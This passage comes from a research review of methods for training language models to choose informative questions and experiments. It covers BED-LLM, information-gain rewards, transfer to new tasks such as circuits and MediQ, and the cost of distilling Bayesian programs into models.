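The trained models were as fast as the untrained ones, while BED-LLM took 25 to 36 times as long. The table probably understates what BED-LLM can do. Choudhury and colleagues reported a 63% success rate on the same animals with Llama 3.1 8B, a model similar in size to the smaller Qwen. Hartmann and colleagues used another version of the software and counted a success only if the model named the target in one of its 20 questions, whereas Choudhury and colleagues also accepted the model's best guess after the last question.

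It is also unclear how much the reward for information contributed. For the first half of the training, the models received only the reward for correct guesses, because they had rarely guessed. The smaller model later guessed specific answers much more often. A comparison with a model trained only on correct guesses would show whether the smaller model also learned to ask better questions.

### Training the belief and calculating the choice

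Training can be combined with calculation done outside the model. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-30B to estimate the probability that a biological hypothesis is true, such as the hypothesis that a drug reduces the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. They gave the models results from related experiments and rewarded accurate probabilities.

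In another test, an agent chose which of 16 experiments to look at next. The trained model did no better than the untrained models when it picked one directly. When software instead used the trained model's probabilities to calculate the expected information gain, the first experiment chosen provided 0.155 bits on average. Models that picked directly, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, got at most 0.062 bits, and random choice got 0.023 bits.

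This comparison favours the calculation, because Igoe and colleagues used one of their own trained models to measure the information gained. When measured by the probability assigned to the correct conclusion, the method was only slightly ahead of Opus 5.

### Whether the skill carries over to other tasks

If training taught a general ability to ask informative questions, it should help with new kinds of problem. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* tested this by training student models on two of its three tasks and testing them on the third. The students did well on the tasks they had practised, but on the new one they succeeded about as often as the untrained model. On circuits, their queries became worse, providing enough information to identify the circuit in 5% of puzzles, compared with 46% for the untrained model's queries.

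The researchers also trained students to rank eight possible queries by how informative they were. This did not carry over to the third task, circuits, either. There the student favoured queries that set most of the inputs to 1, apparently a preference it had picked up from films and words.

Two tasks may be too few to learn a general skill. Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained models on a wider range of decision-making tasks with PAPRIKA, a method that rewards successful attempts but doesn't calculate information gain. According to Hartmann and colleagues, the models also improved on unpractised tasks from the same family. The approach resembles *meta-reinforcement learning*, in which an agent practises on many tasks to learn how to explore a new one.

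ΔBelief-RL, a 2026 method by Auzina and colleagues, rewards each question according to how much the answer raises the probability the model assigns to the correct target. Hartmann and colleagues report that its benefits extended to customer service and personalisation.

Their own evidence of transfer is weak. They tested their models on MediQ, in which a model questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. Training raised the smaller model's accuracy from 46.7% to 47.6% and the larger one's from 54.1% to 54.2%. After training, the smaller model committed to a wrong answer less often, but the larger one did so slightly more often.

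How far training transfers may depend on what the model learns. The models that Jhaveri and colleagues trained on number rules also did better on the blicket task, perhaps because trying the opposite of the last test is a simple habit that suits both tasks. By contrast, estimating film preferences requires a specific calculation that doesn't help with circuits. Transfer was also uneven when Igoe and colleagues trained a model on two areas of biology and tested it on a third. The model's probabilities remained realistic overall, but it lost much of its ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones.

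### Cost and the need for known hypotheses

When someone can write down all the possible hypotheses, running a Bayesian program is usually better than training a language model to imitate it. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, the Bayesian program was more accurate on all three tasks than the language model trained to imitate it. It was also much faster, even though it ran on a CPU and the language model ran on a GPU.

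| Task | Teacher (seconds per puzzle) | Student with written beliefs (seconds per puzzle) |
|---|---|---|
| Circuits | 0.25 | 26 |
| Words | Under 0.7 | 85–97 |
| Films | 3.3 | 120 |

Training each student also took 47 minutes to 3.9 hours on two GPUs. An agent that can run code could instead call the teacher as a tool. Distilling the teacher into a model would make more sense if the skill transferred to problems for which nobody has written such a program.

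The amount of computation that outside calculation requires depends mainly on how the software evaluates hypotheses. In Battleship, the model writes each question as code once, and an ordinary computer can run it on many boards. BED-LLM must consult the language model about every pair of question and candidate. Hartmann and colleagues used 15 questions and 15 candidates, which requires 225 probabilities per turn. An agent that writes its rules as programs, as Schema does, could avoid much of this computation by keeping several programs and running each proposed query through all of them.

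The main difficulty with an unfamiliar system is that nobody can supply a complete list of hypotheses. *BED-LLM* and the method of Yuh and colleagues let the language model extend the list as evidence comes in, but they assign probabilities only to hypotheses on the list.

Information about where the current formulas fail can help the model find a better one. In Yuh and colleagues' tests on the enzyme reactions and the force laws, the final error was highest when Opus 5.5 received neither the fitted formulas' probabilities nor their prediction errors. In one run of their full method, the correct formula, 1 − e^(−kx), was not among the candidates until after nine observations, so no earlier choice of experiment could have made it the leading one.
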